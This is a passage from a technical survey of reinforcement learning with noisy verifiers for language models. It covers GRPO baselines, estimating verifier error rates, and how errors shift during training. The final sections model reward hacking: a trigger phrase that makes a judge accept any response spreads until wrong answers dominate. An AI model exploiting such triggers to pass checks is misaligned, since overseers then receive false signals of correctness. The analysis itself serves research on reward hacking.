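Under either baseline, an accepted response's weight is higher than a rejected one's by 1. With the group mean, the positive and negative weights sum to zero, while the forward correction acts mostly by making rejected responses less likely. When the verifier rejects all eight responses, the group mean produces no update, but the forward correction makes all of them less likely.

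*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that pushing down eight rejected responses makes a correct response more likely on average. If every response in a group is wrong, a fixed baseline lowers the total probability of wrong responses, and probabilities sum to one. The proof assumes a perfect verifier. With noisy verdicts, the same argument shows that pushing down rejected responses raises the pass rate, which also raises accuracy if the error rates are constant and J is positive.

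Groups in which the checker rejects every response can be common. Take a rule-based checker with ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, and a policy that is right 5% of the time. The checker rejects all eight responses in 72% of groups, and under the forward correction about 60% of the average update comes from those groups. With the group mean as the baseline, they contribute nothing, but the other groups make up the difference. For example, when the checker accepts exactly one response, that response gets a weight of 0.875, compared with 0.2 under the forward correction. Over many groups, the two average updates are the same apart from a factor of 7/8 from including each response in its own baseline.

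### Does the fixed baseline make updates less random?

The answer depends on the size of ∇ log π for correct and for wrong responses. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is the average of the verdicts, weighted by the squared norm of each response's ∇ log π.

If all gradients are about equally long, this is the pass rate, which the group mean estimates. For example, with ρ⁺ = 0.1, ρ⁻ = 0.2 and an accuracy of 5%, the pass rate is 13.5%. The average squared weight is then 0.12 with the pass rate as the baseline and 0.56 with the forward correction, so the forward updates are much noisier.

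The one-logit model from the mean-field analysis gives the opposite result at this accuracy. A correct response has a gradient of 0.95 and a wrong one −0.05, so the few correct responses largely determine the best baseline. That baseline is 0.765, close to the forward correction's 0.8, and the forward correction has less than a third of the variance of the pass-rate baseline. But at an accuracy of 50%, the forward correction has about twice the variance of the pass-rate baseline, and at 95% its variance is slightly higher.

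A language model can be wrong in many ways, each with its own gradient, and making one less likely may just make another more likely. The assumption of equal lengths is probably closer to this case than the assumption of a single logit. If so, the forward correction has no general advantage in variance.

### Experiments with related baselines

Nie and colleagues don't test the forward correction, but they do compare a fixed baseline with the group mean. They give accepted responses an advantage of +1 and rejected ones −1. This is a baseline of 0.5 with the result doubled, or twice the forward weights at ρ⁻ = 0.5. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K without adding noise to the verdicts. (They call their comparison method DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, so the table lists it as GRPO.)

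| Responses per prompt | GRPO | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 seeds) | 73.8% (7 seeds) |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 seeds) | 85.8% (5 seeds) |

In a logged GRPO run with four responses per prompt, all four were wrong in 55% of groups and all four were right in 14.5%, so about 69% of groups produced no update. Doubling the group size removed most of the difference between the methods, which supports the explanation that uniform groups were the main obstacle.

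The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The model scored only 25.5% on school problems before training, which is low for its size, so much of what it needed to learn may have been how to finish an answer in the expected form. Lowering the probability of every response in a failed group could teach that quickly. The policy mostly became better at finding solutions it could already produce. When Nie and colleagues sampled repeatedly, the fixed baseline raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 11.9 points, but the share solved at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points.

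Xu, He and colleagues take the opposite view of groups with no accepted response. They argue that such a group gives the policy examples of what to avoid but not of where to move, and that pushing it hard away from rejected responses may just lead to new failures. Their method, NOPO (Negative-Only Policy Optimization), is designed for verifiers that almost never reject a correct response. With ρ⁻ = 0, the forward weights would be 0 for accepted responses and −1 for rejected ones. NOPO also learns only from rejections, but it multiplies each push by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. With three of eight accepted, the push is 3/8 of full strength, and with none accepted it is zero.

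At the start of training, this gives a rejected response a weight of −0.375, the same as it would get from the group mean. NOPO is therefore close to Dr. GRPO with the positive half removed. It also penalizes a response less once its probability has fallen below its level in the reference policy.

Xu, He and colleagues measured how often a policy solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts on five code, logic and mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, NOPO averaged 52.9% and GRPO 48.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52.1% and 48.3%. NOPO did better in nine of the ten comparisons, so a policy can evidently learn from rejections alone. But NOPO ignores the all-rejected groups that Nie and colleagues consider valuable, so its gains must come from something else.

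### Combining the weights with GRPO

Like the backward correction, the forward weights have no effect if a trainer feeds them to GRPO in place of the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after group normalization.

Multiplying GRPO's normalized advantages by the signed weights makes the advantages of rejected responses positive. With three of eight responses accepted, the advantages are +1.29 for accepted responses and −0.77 for rejected ones. Multiplying them by the weights, 0.2 and −0.8, gives +0.26 and +0.62, so training would favour the rejected responses. Multiplying by the weights' absolute values avoids this and gives +0.26 and −0.62. The weights can also replace the advantages altogether.

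When the verifier rejects the whole group, all eight responses get −0.8 if the weights replace the advantages. If the weights only rescale the advantages, the group still produces no update, because the advantages are all zero. Replacing the advantages also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. An experiment that compares such a method with ordinary GRPO may therefore measure the effect of prompt weighting as well as that of the baseline.

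A constant baseline does not change the average update without clipping, but clipping limits increases and decreases in probability at different points. Once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the responses, a correction that mostly lowers probabilities therefore has a slightly different average effect from one that balances increases and decreases.

### Estimating ρ⁻ through appeals

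To estimate the false-negative rate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues add an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks some of the responses that the rule-based checker rejected. For example, if the reference answer is 1/3, the model would accept a rejected answer of 12/36. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10% of the rejected responses.

ρ⁻ is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, so it differs from the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a checker with no false positives checks 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct, and accepts 240. It rejects 760, and the small model rechecks 76 of them. If six of these appeals succeed, about 60 of the 760 rejections were mistakes, and the estimate of ρ⁻ is 60/(240 + 60) = 0.2. With so few successful appeals, chance could easily put the estimate anywhere from 0.13 to 0.26, so it makes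 sense to average over many training steps.

The small model's errors distort the estimate more, because most rejected responses are wrong. If it identifies all 60 correct responses that were rejected but also accepts 70 of the 700 wrong ones, the estimate of ρ⁻ becomes 130/370, or 0.35. This has little effect on the forward correction, where a poor estimate of ρ⁻ only moves the baseline, but in the backward correction it would rescale the whole reward.

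### What Cai and colleagues found

Cai and colleagues tested both corrections on mathematical reasoning, with artificial noise and with real verifiers. Both improved on uncorrected training, and the forward correction was more stable under heavier noise. In the first version of the paper, they also reported that the forward correction converged faster, but the revised abstract omits this finding.

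The difference in scale could explain why the forward correction is more stable. At ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = 0.4, the backward correction gives accepted and rejected responses scores of 3 and −2, while the forward correction gives them weights of 0.4 and −0.6. With the same learning rate and plain gradient steps, the backward correction's average step is five times as long as the forward correction's. The forward correction in effect lowers the learning rate as J falls, and a smaller learning rate might make the backward correction just as stable.

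Gupta and Joshi report their largest gain when false negatives depend on the format of the answer, where the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains over training on a rule-based checker's verdicts were between 1.2 and 2.8 points. When reference answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang found no consistent gain, even with the true noise rates.

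The gain of 10.8 points is surprising, because format-dependent errors violate the class-conditional assumption behind the correction. The correction can't have removed a bias against the rejected format, since subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged whatever causes the errors. The gain may instead come from groups in which the checker rejects every answer. If all eight answers are in a form that the checker can't parse, GRPO gets no learning signal from them, whereas forward weights that replace the advantages make that form less likely. The policy may then shift to a form that the checker accepts. This would raise its score by fitting its answers to the checker, which is useful but different from recovering the true gradient.

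Uncorrected noise also affected abilities that the training didn't target. Gupta and Joshi cite a drop in Llama-3.2-3B's score from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. A shorter average update wouldn't cause a loss of that size. The loss might come from updates that were more random, or from a systematic error that changed how the model writes its answers.

### Is it the correction or the second verifier?

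The appeals mechanism brings in a second verifier, which can improve training without any correction to the gradient. *TinyV* tests this directly. Xu, Li and colleagues send the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model and reward the responses that it judges to be correct. Gupta and Joshi list this result alongside two others in which a better verifier replaces or supplements a rule:

| Change to the training | Gradient correction? | Gain in points |
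|---|---|---|
| Corrections of Cai and colleagues, real verifiers | yes | 1.2–2.8 |
| TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks rejections | no | 2.6–2.8 |
| Rules first, then a model-based verifier | no | 2.3 |
| xVerify, a trained verifier, in place of the rule-based Math-Verify | no | 0.8 |

The studies used different models and benchmarks, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. But a second verifier alone can produce gains as large as the corrections produced with real verifiers, and *TinyV* adds only 6% to the time per training step.

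Rechecking only a tenth of the rejections should correct far fewer errors than rechecking all of them. In the example above, overturning the mistakes found among 76 randomly chosen rejections lowers ρ⁻ from 0.2 to 0.18, while rechecking all 760 with a perfect second verifier would lower it to zero. If appeals cover a random 10% of rejections, most of their benefit would therefore have to come from the estimate of ρ⁻. But that estimate is used only to set the baseline, and a guess might work nearly as well.

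Artificial noise makes the two effects easier to separate, because the experimenters know ρ⁻ and don't need a second verifier. For real verifiers, a fair test would compare at least four runs: the rule's verdicts alone, the same verdicts with successful appeals counted as accepted, forward weights with a fixed guess for ρ⁻, and forward weights with the estimated ρ⁻. If the last two scored the same, the gain would come from the baseline, not from knowing the false-negative rate.

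## Can the error rates be identified?

Verdicts alone can't reveal a verifier's error rates. They determine only the pass rate, and μ = ρ⁺ + Jp is one equation in three unknowns: the two error rates and the policy's accuracy p. If a verifier accepts half of a policy's responses, all of these explanations fit:

| ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Accuracy p | J | Pass rate μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
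| 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.30 | −0.6 | 0.50 |

The policy could be right 70% of the time or 25%, and the verifier could even accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. Collecting more verdicts would only give a more precise estimate of the 50% pass rate. Tracking the pass rate during training doesn't help either, because each checkpoint adds one equation (its pass rate) and one unknown (its accuracy), so we remain two equations short.

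The pass rate alone doesn't determine both error rates, even when one of them is known. If unit tests never reject a correct program, a pass rate of 50% fits an accuracy of 50% with no false positives, but it also fits an accuracy of 25% with a false-positive rate ρ⁺ of 1/3. Estimating the rates therefore takes extra data or an extra assumption.

### What pass rates can show with an assumption

Suppose J is positive and the error rates are the same on every prompt. The pass rate on any set of prompts then lies between ρ⁺, the rate if the policy were always wrong, and 1 − ρ⁻, the rate if it were always right. Pass rates therefore bound the error rates without any labels. If a policy passes 15% of the time on hard problems and 80% on easy ones, ρ⁺ is at most 0.15 and ρ⁻ is at most 0.20, so J is at least 0.65.

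The bounds become exact if the policy never solves the hard problems and always solves the easy ones. Research on noisy labels uses a general version of this assumption. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013) show that noisy data can determine the noise levels if neither class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's, and if a second condition holds that plays the same role as J > 0. For a verifier, the first condition means that some recognizable kinds of response must be almost certainly wrong and others almost certainly right.

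A trainer has to choose these extreme cases in advance. If a prompt has a 10% pass rate and the trainer samples eight responses, the verifier has a 43% chance of rejecting them all, so the lowest pass rate in the data will probably be zero even if ρ⁺ is 0.1.

The assumption of constant rates is a bigger problem, because the rates are most likely to differ on extreme prompts. For example, if the earlier verifier from Gupta and Joshi's survey made no false positives, its J would be 0.51 on the hardest problems and 0.99 on the easiest. If the policy solved 30% of the hard problems and 95% of the easy ones, the pass rates would be 15% and 94%. The bound would then put J at 0.79 or more, even though J is only 0.51 on the hard problems.

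### Labeling a sample of responses

The most direct method is to have someone mark a calibration set and count the verifier's mistakes on the correct and the wrong responses. El Mansouri and colleagues prove how many labels are enough. To estimate J with a relative error of at most δ, except with probability η, each class needs at least

m = 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

responses. They held out a fifth of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, which gave them 747 correct and 747 wrong responses. At 95% confidence, the formula guarantees that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value. That is a relative error of up to 23.5% for Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 18.4% for AceMath-7B-RM.

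The formula is cautious because it has to hold for any error rates. With the measured rates, the usual normal approximation gives 95% margins of about 10% and 6%. The next table compares the two for a relative error of 20%, assuming ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are equal in the second case.

| J | Labels per class, guaranteed | Labels per class, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 450 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 880 | 140 |
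| 0.3 | 2,400 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4,800 |

Both grow with 1/J², so the verifiers that most need correcting are also the most expensive to calibrate.

The smaller class, whether correct or incorrect responses, limits how precisely the error rates can be estimated. If a policy is right 5% of the time, 1,000 randomly chosen responses contain only about 50 correct ones. El Mansouri and colleagues avoided this by corrupting half of their correct answers, which balanced the classes but tested the reward model on artificial mistakes instead of the policy's own.

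Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive how far this kind of mismatch can mislead. They study evaluators who measure a judge's error rates once and then use them to correct the scores of many different agents. If the calibration set gives ρ̂⁺, ρ̂⁻ and Ĵ, but the true rates on an agent's own outputs are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, the estimate of the agent's accuracy is wrong by

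[p(ρ̂⁻ − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)(ρ⁺ − ρ̂⁺)] / Ĵ

AceMath-7B-RM had a ρ⁺ of 0.02 and a ρ⁻ of 0.392 on the calibration set. Suppose that it accepts 20% of the policy's own mistakes, and that the policy is right 30% of the time. Using the calibration rates would then give an estimated accuracy of 51%. The true J would be 0.41, compared with 0.59 on the calibration set. Labeling more corrupted answers would make the estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

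In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, a correction with one fixed pair of error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When Ameur and colleagues labeled a random sample of each agent's own outputs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The equivalent in RLVR is to label randomly chosen responses from the current policy, preferably from different prompts. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimates that eight responses to one prompt carry about as much information about a checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

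### When the labels are wrong

Calibration treats the annotators' labels as the truth. If the annotators make mistakes, it measures how often the verifier disagrees with them, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. For example, a verifier might have ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, and an annotator might mislabel 5% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the verifier. If the policy is right 30% of the time, J then appears to be 0.61 instead of 0.7.

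If the policy is right only 5% of the time, the same annotator makes J appear to be 0.35. Wrong responses are so common that half of the responses the annotator labels correct are actually wrong, which raises the apparent false-negative rate to 0.55. We can correct for this if we know the annotator's error rates and if the annotator and the verifier err independently, but someone then has to measure those rates. Cai and colleagues' appeals mechanism uses a small model as the annotator, so it has the same weakness.

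Even careful labels can change a lot when reviewed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines 2,821 programs that passed a training test suite but failed a stricter one, which makes them look like false positives. A human adjudicator signed written rules for deciding which programs were wrong. Over four versions of the rules, the share of programs counted as wrong fell from 69% to 48%. Many of the others had failed because the stricter tests were defective, used invalid inputs or expected a different convention.

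### Comparing several verifiers

A second verifier can replace labels if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Medical researchers developed this idea for diagnostic tests when no perfect test existed. If the same people take two tests, each person has one of four combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination add up to one, so they give three independent equations. These equations contain five unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people who are ill.

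Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, add a second population with a different disease prevalence. This adds three equations but only one unknown, so there are six of each. Adding a third test instead also makes the number of equations equal the number of unknowns.

| Verifiers | Sets of responses | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
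| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's method to machine classifiers. In RLVR, the two populations could be easy and hard prompts, or responses from two checkpoints. The policy's accuracy must differ between the populations, while both verifiers' error rates must stay the same. But a difference in difficulty large enough to change the accuracy may also change the error rates.

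The approach with three or more raters goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the error rates of several observers by maximum likelihood. To see why it works, consider how often two verifiers agree. If their errors are independent once we know whether a response is correct, they can agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness. The covariance of their verdicts is then

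c₁₂ = p(1 − p) J₁J₂

Suppose that p is 0.3 and the three verifiers have J values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The covariances are c₁₂ = 0.0882, c₁₃ = 0.0735 and c₂₃ = 0.063. Someone who sees only the verdicts can calculate c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = 0.1029, which equals p(1 − p)J₁². A fourth number supplies p. Ameur and colleagues use the third central moment, the average product of the three verdicts after subtracting each verifier's pass rate:

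T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) J₁J₂J₃

Here T is 0.01764, and T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) equals (1 − 2p)²/[p(1 − p)], or 0.76, so p is either 0.3 or 0.7. If every J is positive, p must be 0.3 because T is positive. Then J₁ = √(0.1029/0.21) = 0.7, and the first verifier's ρ⁺ is its pass rate minus J₁p.

The condition J > 0 is essential because we can't tell whether J is positive by comparing verifiers. If we swap the labels "correct" and "wrong" on every response, accuracy becomes 0.7 and every J changes sign, but the verdicts stay the same. The sign of J determines whether uncorrected training improves the policy.

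### Judges that make the same mistakes

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the three verifiers are copies of one another, they always agree, and the equations above have the solution p = μ and J = 1. The method would then estimate that the verifiers make no errors, however many mistakes they share. Partly shared mistakes also bias the estimates toward perfect accuracy.

Language models do share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth. The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, k judges are then worth

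k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones, which gives 2.18 for nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce less than one such item. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was only 0.047 higher for two models from the same family than for two from different families, and asking the models to reason first increased it. The Dawid–Skene method recovered the human majority label for 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, but it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

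When a judge marks an answer against a reference, the truth is usually clearer than in these tasks, and errors may overlap less. But Kohli found almost the same dependence when judges chose the better of two responses, including responses to mathematics and coding problems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

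A rule-based checker and a model judge may be a better pair. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, its verdicts on wrong answers never vary, so they can't be correlated with the judge's. Only errors on correct answers could then be dependent, for instance if unusual notation causes both to reject a correct answer.

One way to handle dependence is to put a limit on it and report every accuracy that fits within the limit. In an example by Ameur and colleagues, the true accuracy is 52.5%. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gives a range from 41% to 60%. The right limit can't be worked out from the three judges' verdicts, so it has to come from labels or from a judgment made beforehand. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random human labeling whenever there is a budget for it. In their simulations, making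 the judges more dependent raised the error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while labeling a random 10% kept the error below one point.

### Asking the same verifier again

Running a deterministic checker again on the same output gives the same verdict, so repeated calls add no equations for estimating its error rates.

Repeated calls to a language model that samples its verdicts can give different answers, but they may still add little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this on VerifyBench, where the task is to decide whether a response agrees with a reference answer. They collected ten verdicts per item from seven open-weight models under three prompts. On the easier of the benchmark's two parts, verdicts on the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten calls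 were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many calls would be equivalent to only two independent ones.

If the calls were independent, three per item would be enough to identify the rates. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model that assumes independence to 42 combinations of judge, prompt and difficulty. It underestimated ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ every time, typically by 0.31, and its 95% interval for ρ⁺ never contained the value calculated from human labels. The reason is the same as with the three copies. A judge that makes the same mistake ten times looks consistent, and a model that assumes independence gives consistent judges lower estimated error rates.

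They then added a parameter for the correlation. With this parameter, four calls per item no longer guarantee a unique solution, but five do for almost all parameter values. On the easier part, the new 95% intervals contained the true ρ⁺ in 19 of 21 settings, but they were 0.53 wide on average (for example, from 0.1 to 0.63). That width reflects how little can be learned from repeated calls, and it makes the intervals of little use for setting a correction.

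### Answers known to be correct

Some answers are correct by construction, so nobody needs to label them. If the reference is 1/2, then 2/4 and 1/2 followed by a full stop are also correct, and a verifier that rejects either has made a false negative. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used such rewrites in the audit of four checker configurations mentioned earlier. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, though some of the rewrites deliberately changed the meaning.

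Most failures had trivial causes. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the wrong rejections by the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used checker. It rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed whitespace or punctuation and none of the unreduced fractions. Another checker made no mistakes when it returned a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent answers. During training, a crash or timeout is a false negative if the software records it as a reward of zero.

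To estimate ρ⁻ from these percentages, we have to weight the rejection rate for each form by the share of the policy's correct answers written that way, because a policy doesn't use each form as often as the audit does. If a tenth of those answers have stray whitespace or punctuation and the checker accepts all the others, ρ⁻ is 0.037. The default configuration rejected 20% of all the rewrites, but a policy that writes clean answers could easily have a lower ρ⁻. Xin nevertheless describes the audit's result as a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real outputs, since real outputs also contain forms that the rewrites leave out.

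Rewrites provide information about ρ⁺ only if they change the answer's value. Such rewrites can expose false positives, such as the off-by-one answers that one checker accepted for large numbers. But the experimenter chooses these mistakes, as with the corrupted answers of El Mansouri and colleagues, and the policy may make different ones.

A checker that never accepts wrong answers is another source of responses known to be correct. The fraction of these that a model judge rejects gives the judge's false-negative rate, ρ⁻, on answers in forms the checker can read. The rate may be higher on other answers.

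### What a wrong estimate does to training

The forward correction tolerates a wrong estimate of ρ⁻, which only moves its baseline. The backward correction divides by Ĵ, the estimate of J, so its average gradient is J/Ĵ times the clean one. With Dr. GRPO, a wrong but positive Ĵ therefore changes the size of the average update but not its direction. If Ĵ is 24% too high, the average update is 81% of the right size.

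With a KL penalty, a wrong Ĵ also moves the optimum, because the effective penalty becomes βĴ/J. In the earlier example with a reference accuracy of 0.2, β = 0.5 and J = 0.5, correcting with the true J raises the optimal accuracy from 0.40 to 0.65. An estimate of 0.6 gives 0.57, and an estimate of 0.4 gives 0.75, which is higher only because the penalty is weaker than the trainer intended. With the much smaller β that most of the experiments use, the optimum barely moves.

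GRPO is more sensitive. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that wrong rates act as a scaling factor on the divisor, but their theorem takes the divisor as given, and their algorithm calculates √Z from the same wrong rates. In large groups,

Ĵ²Z = (μ − ρ̂⁺)(1 − ρ̂⁻ − μ)

which is negative whenever a prompt's pass rate is below the estimated false-positive rate. Suppose that ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, but the trainer believes that ρ⁺ is 0.2. Z is then negative on every prompt that the policy solves less than 14% of the time, however many responses it samples. The algorithm then falls back on √ε, which can give those prompts enormous weight. Setting ρ̂⁺ to zero is much safer, since it only halves the advantages on a prompt with an accuracy of 5%. A large set of prompts with a pass rate below ρ̂⁺ is also a warning that the estimate is too high, because under constant rates and a positive J no pass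 rate can be lower than ρ⁺.

An estimate of J with the wrong sign is far worse than one of the wrong size, because it reverses every update and trains the policy to give wrong answers. This is a real risk when J is small. With a J of 0.1, equal error rates and 100 calibration responses per class, the estimate is negative about 8% of the time. It can also land just above zero, and an estimate of 0.01 would make the reward gradient ten times too large. Zhang and Martinez saw the sign problem with real judges. When J was about 0.16 and they revealed the labels of only five to seven items, 6 of 15 fits ranked correct responses below wrong ones.

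Even a perfect estimate of the average rates leaves the prompts wrongly weighted relative to one another, as we saw with the backward correction. Separate rates for different kinds of prompt would fix this, but each kind needs its own labels. If El Mansouri and colleagues had split their 747 responses per class into four levels of difficulty, the guaranteed margin for each J would have doubled to 0.22.

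Dividing outputs into finer groups can leave too few labeled examples in many of them. Ameur and colleagues sorted agents' outputs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five correct and five wrong labeled examples in each group. Qualifying groups covered an average of 21% of an agent's outputs with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Correcting each group separately left an average error in estimated accuracy of 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. Labeling a random 12% of the agent's own outputs reduced the error to about 2 points, but this estimates only the agent's overall accuracy, not the separate values of J needed to correct the weights in training.

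## What happens when errors depend on what the policy writes?

A verifier's error rates can change during training even if the verifier itself doesn't. If it accepts some kinds of wrong answer and rejects others, its false-positive rate depends on which kinds the policy writes, and training leads the policy to write more of the kinds that pass. A verifier that starts with a J of 0.89 can eventually give most of its rewards to wrong answers, and correcting its verdicts with the measured error rates doesn't prevent this.

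### Error rates as averages

For a given prompt, let α(y) be the probability that the verifier accepts response y. For a deterministic checker, α is always 0 or 1. Under class-conditional noise, α has one value for all correct responses and another for all wrong ones. When α varies within these classes, the false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the average of α over the wrong responses that the policy writes, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the average of 1 − α over the correct ones. These averages change with the policy's probabilities, even though α stays fixed.

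Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose ρ⁺ rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model generating the answers became stronger. At 0.83, J is positive only if the verifier rejects fewer than 17% of correct answers. Training against a verifier can change the rates quickly. In one run by Egashira and colleagues, ρ⁺ rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps.

The effect of a wrong answer key also depends on the policy. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. If the answer is inactive, every response gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If it is active, J is negative, and training makes responses that match the wrong answer more common. Formally, an inactive answer must have a probability of exactly zero, which a language model hardly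 ever assigns to any text, so in practice the distinction is one of degree.

Inactive errors also reduce performance. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some of the reference answers with text the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with a tenth of the answers replaced and 36.1% with half replaced.

### Three ways to raise the pass rate

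The pass rate is μ = p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺. When all three quantities depend on the policy, the product rule gives

∇μ = J∇p + (1 − p)∇ρ⁺ − p∇ρ⁻

The first term is the gradient from the constant-rate case. The second rewards the policy for replacing wrong answers that fail with wrong answers that pass. Its weight is 1 − p, so it counts most while the policy is usually wrong. The third rewards the policy for putting correct answers into forms that the verifier accepts, such as radians instead of degrees.

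The last two terms don't involve ∇p. They affect J in opposite ways, because lowering ρ⁻ makes the verifier more informative and raising ρ⁺ makes it less informative.

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology that Rad and colleagues use to interpret GRPO, shows how the rates move. Suppose the policy writes several kinds of response, and kind i has share xᵢ and acceptance probability αᵢ. Each kind then grows in proportion to its reward above the average:

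dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(αᵢ − μ)

Adding up the correct kinds gives dp/dt = J p(1 − p), so the current value of J still determines whether accuracy is rising or falling. Applying the same equation within each class gives

dρ⁺/dt = variance of α among wrong responses

dρ⁻/dt = −(variance of α among correct responses)

Variances are never negative, so for any fixed verifier ρ⁺ never falls and ρ⁻ never rises. Class-conditional noise is the special case in which both variances are zero. The pass rate grows at a rate equal to the variance of α across all responses, so it never falls, even if accuracy does.

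Systematic false negatives therefore tend to become rarer during training. Suppose a policy is initially right 20% of the time, with half of its correct answers in radians and half in degrees. The checker accepts the correct answers in radians and rejects everything else. By t = 5, accuracy reaches 95%, compared with 97% under a perfect verifier, and ρ⁻ has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.01.

### A trigger that always passes

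Systematic false positives can behave very differently. Suppose a policy starts with three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Kind of response | Initial share | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 90% of the time |
| Wrong, no trigger | 79% | never |
| Wrong, with a trigger | 1% | always |

The trigger could be a phrase that makes a model judge accept any response. At the start, the verifier accepts 1 in 80 wrong responses, so ρ⁺ is 0.0125 and J is 0.8875. Few of the verifiers measured earlier do as well.

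Under replicator dynamics, each kind's share at time t is proportional to its initial share times exp(αt). This gives:

| Time t | Accuracy p | Wrong with trigger | ρ⁺ | J | Pass rate μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 2 | 58% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 6% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 82% |
| 6.6 | 90% | 9% | 0.90 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 91% |
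| 20 | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 93% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 95% |
| 50 | 12% | 88% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 99% |

The ratio of triggered to correct responses rises from the start, because the verifier accepts triggered responses slightly more often. Accuracy rises at first only because both kinds of response replace ordinary wrong answers. By t = 4, more than half of the growth in the pass rate comes from the second term of the gradient, the shift towards wrong answers that pass. Accuracy peaks at 90.3% exactly when J reaches zero, then falls as triggered responses replace correct ones.

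Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. Here, accuracy does rise while J is positive and fall once it is negative, but the initial J of 0.89 doesn't predict the reversal. A verifier that accepted each wrong response with probability 0.5 would start with a J of 0.4, yet it would bring accuracy to 100%. In the long run, only the kinds of response with the highest acceptance probability survive. The outcome therefore depends on whether some kind of wrong response is accepted more often than every kind of correct one, which can't be determined from average error rates.

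Making the trigger rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If the trigger started at one response in a million instead of one in a hundred, accuracy would fall back to 50% at about t = 122 instead of t = 30. (With eight samples per prompt, real training might never encounter such a rare trigger. The equation assumes that the policy feels the effect of every response, however unlikely.)

If the verifier always accepted correct answers, triggered responses would have no advantage over them. The ratio of correct to triggered responses would stay at its initial value of 20 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 20/21, or about 95%. J would stay positive as it approached zero.

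The pass rate does contain a warning, though an unreliable one. Rearranging the formula for μ gives

μ − (1 − ρ⁻) = −(1 − p)J

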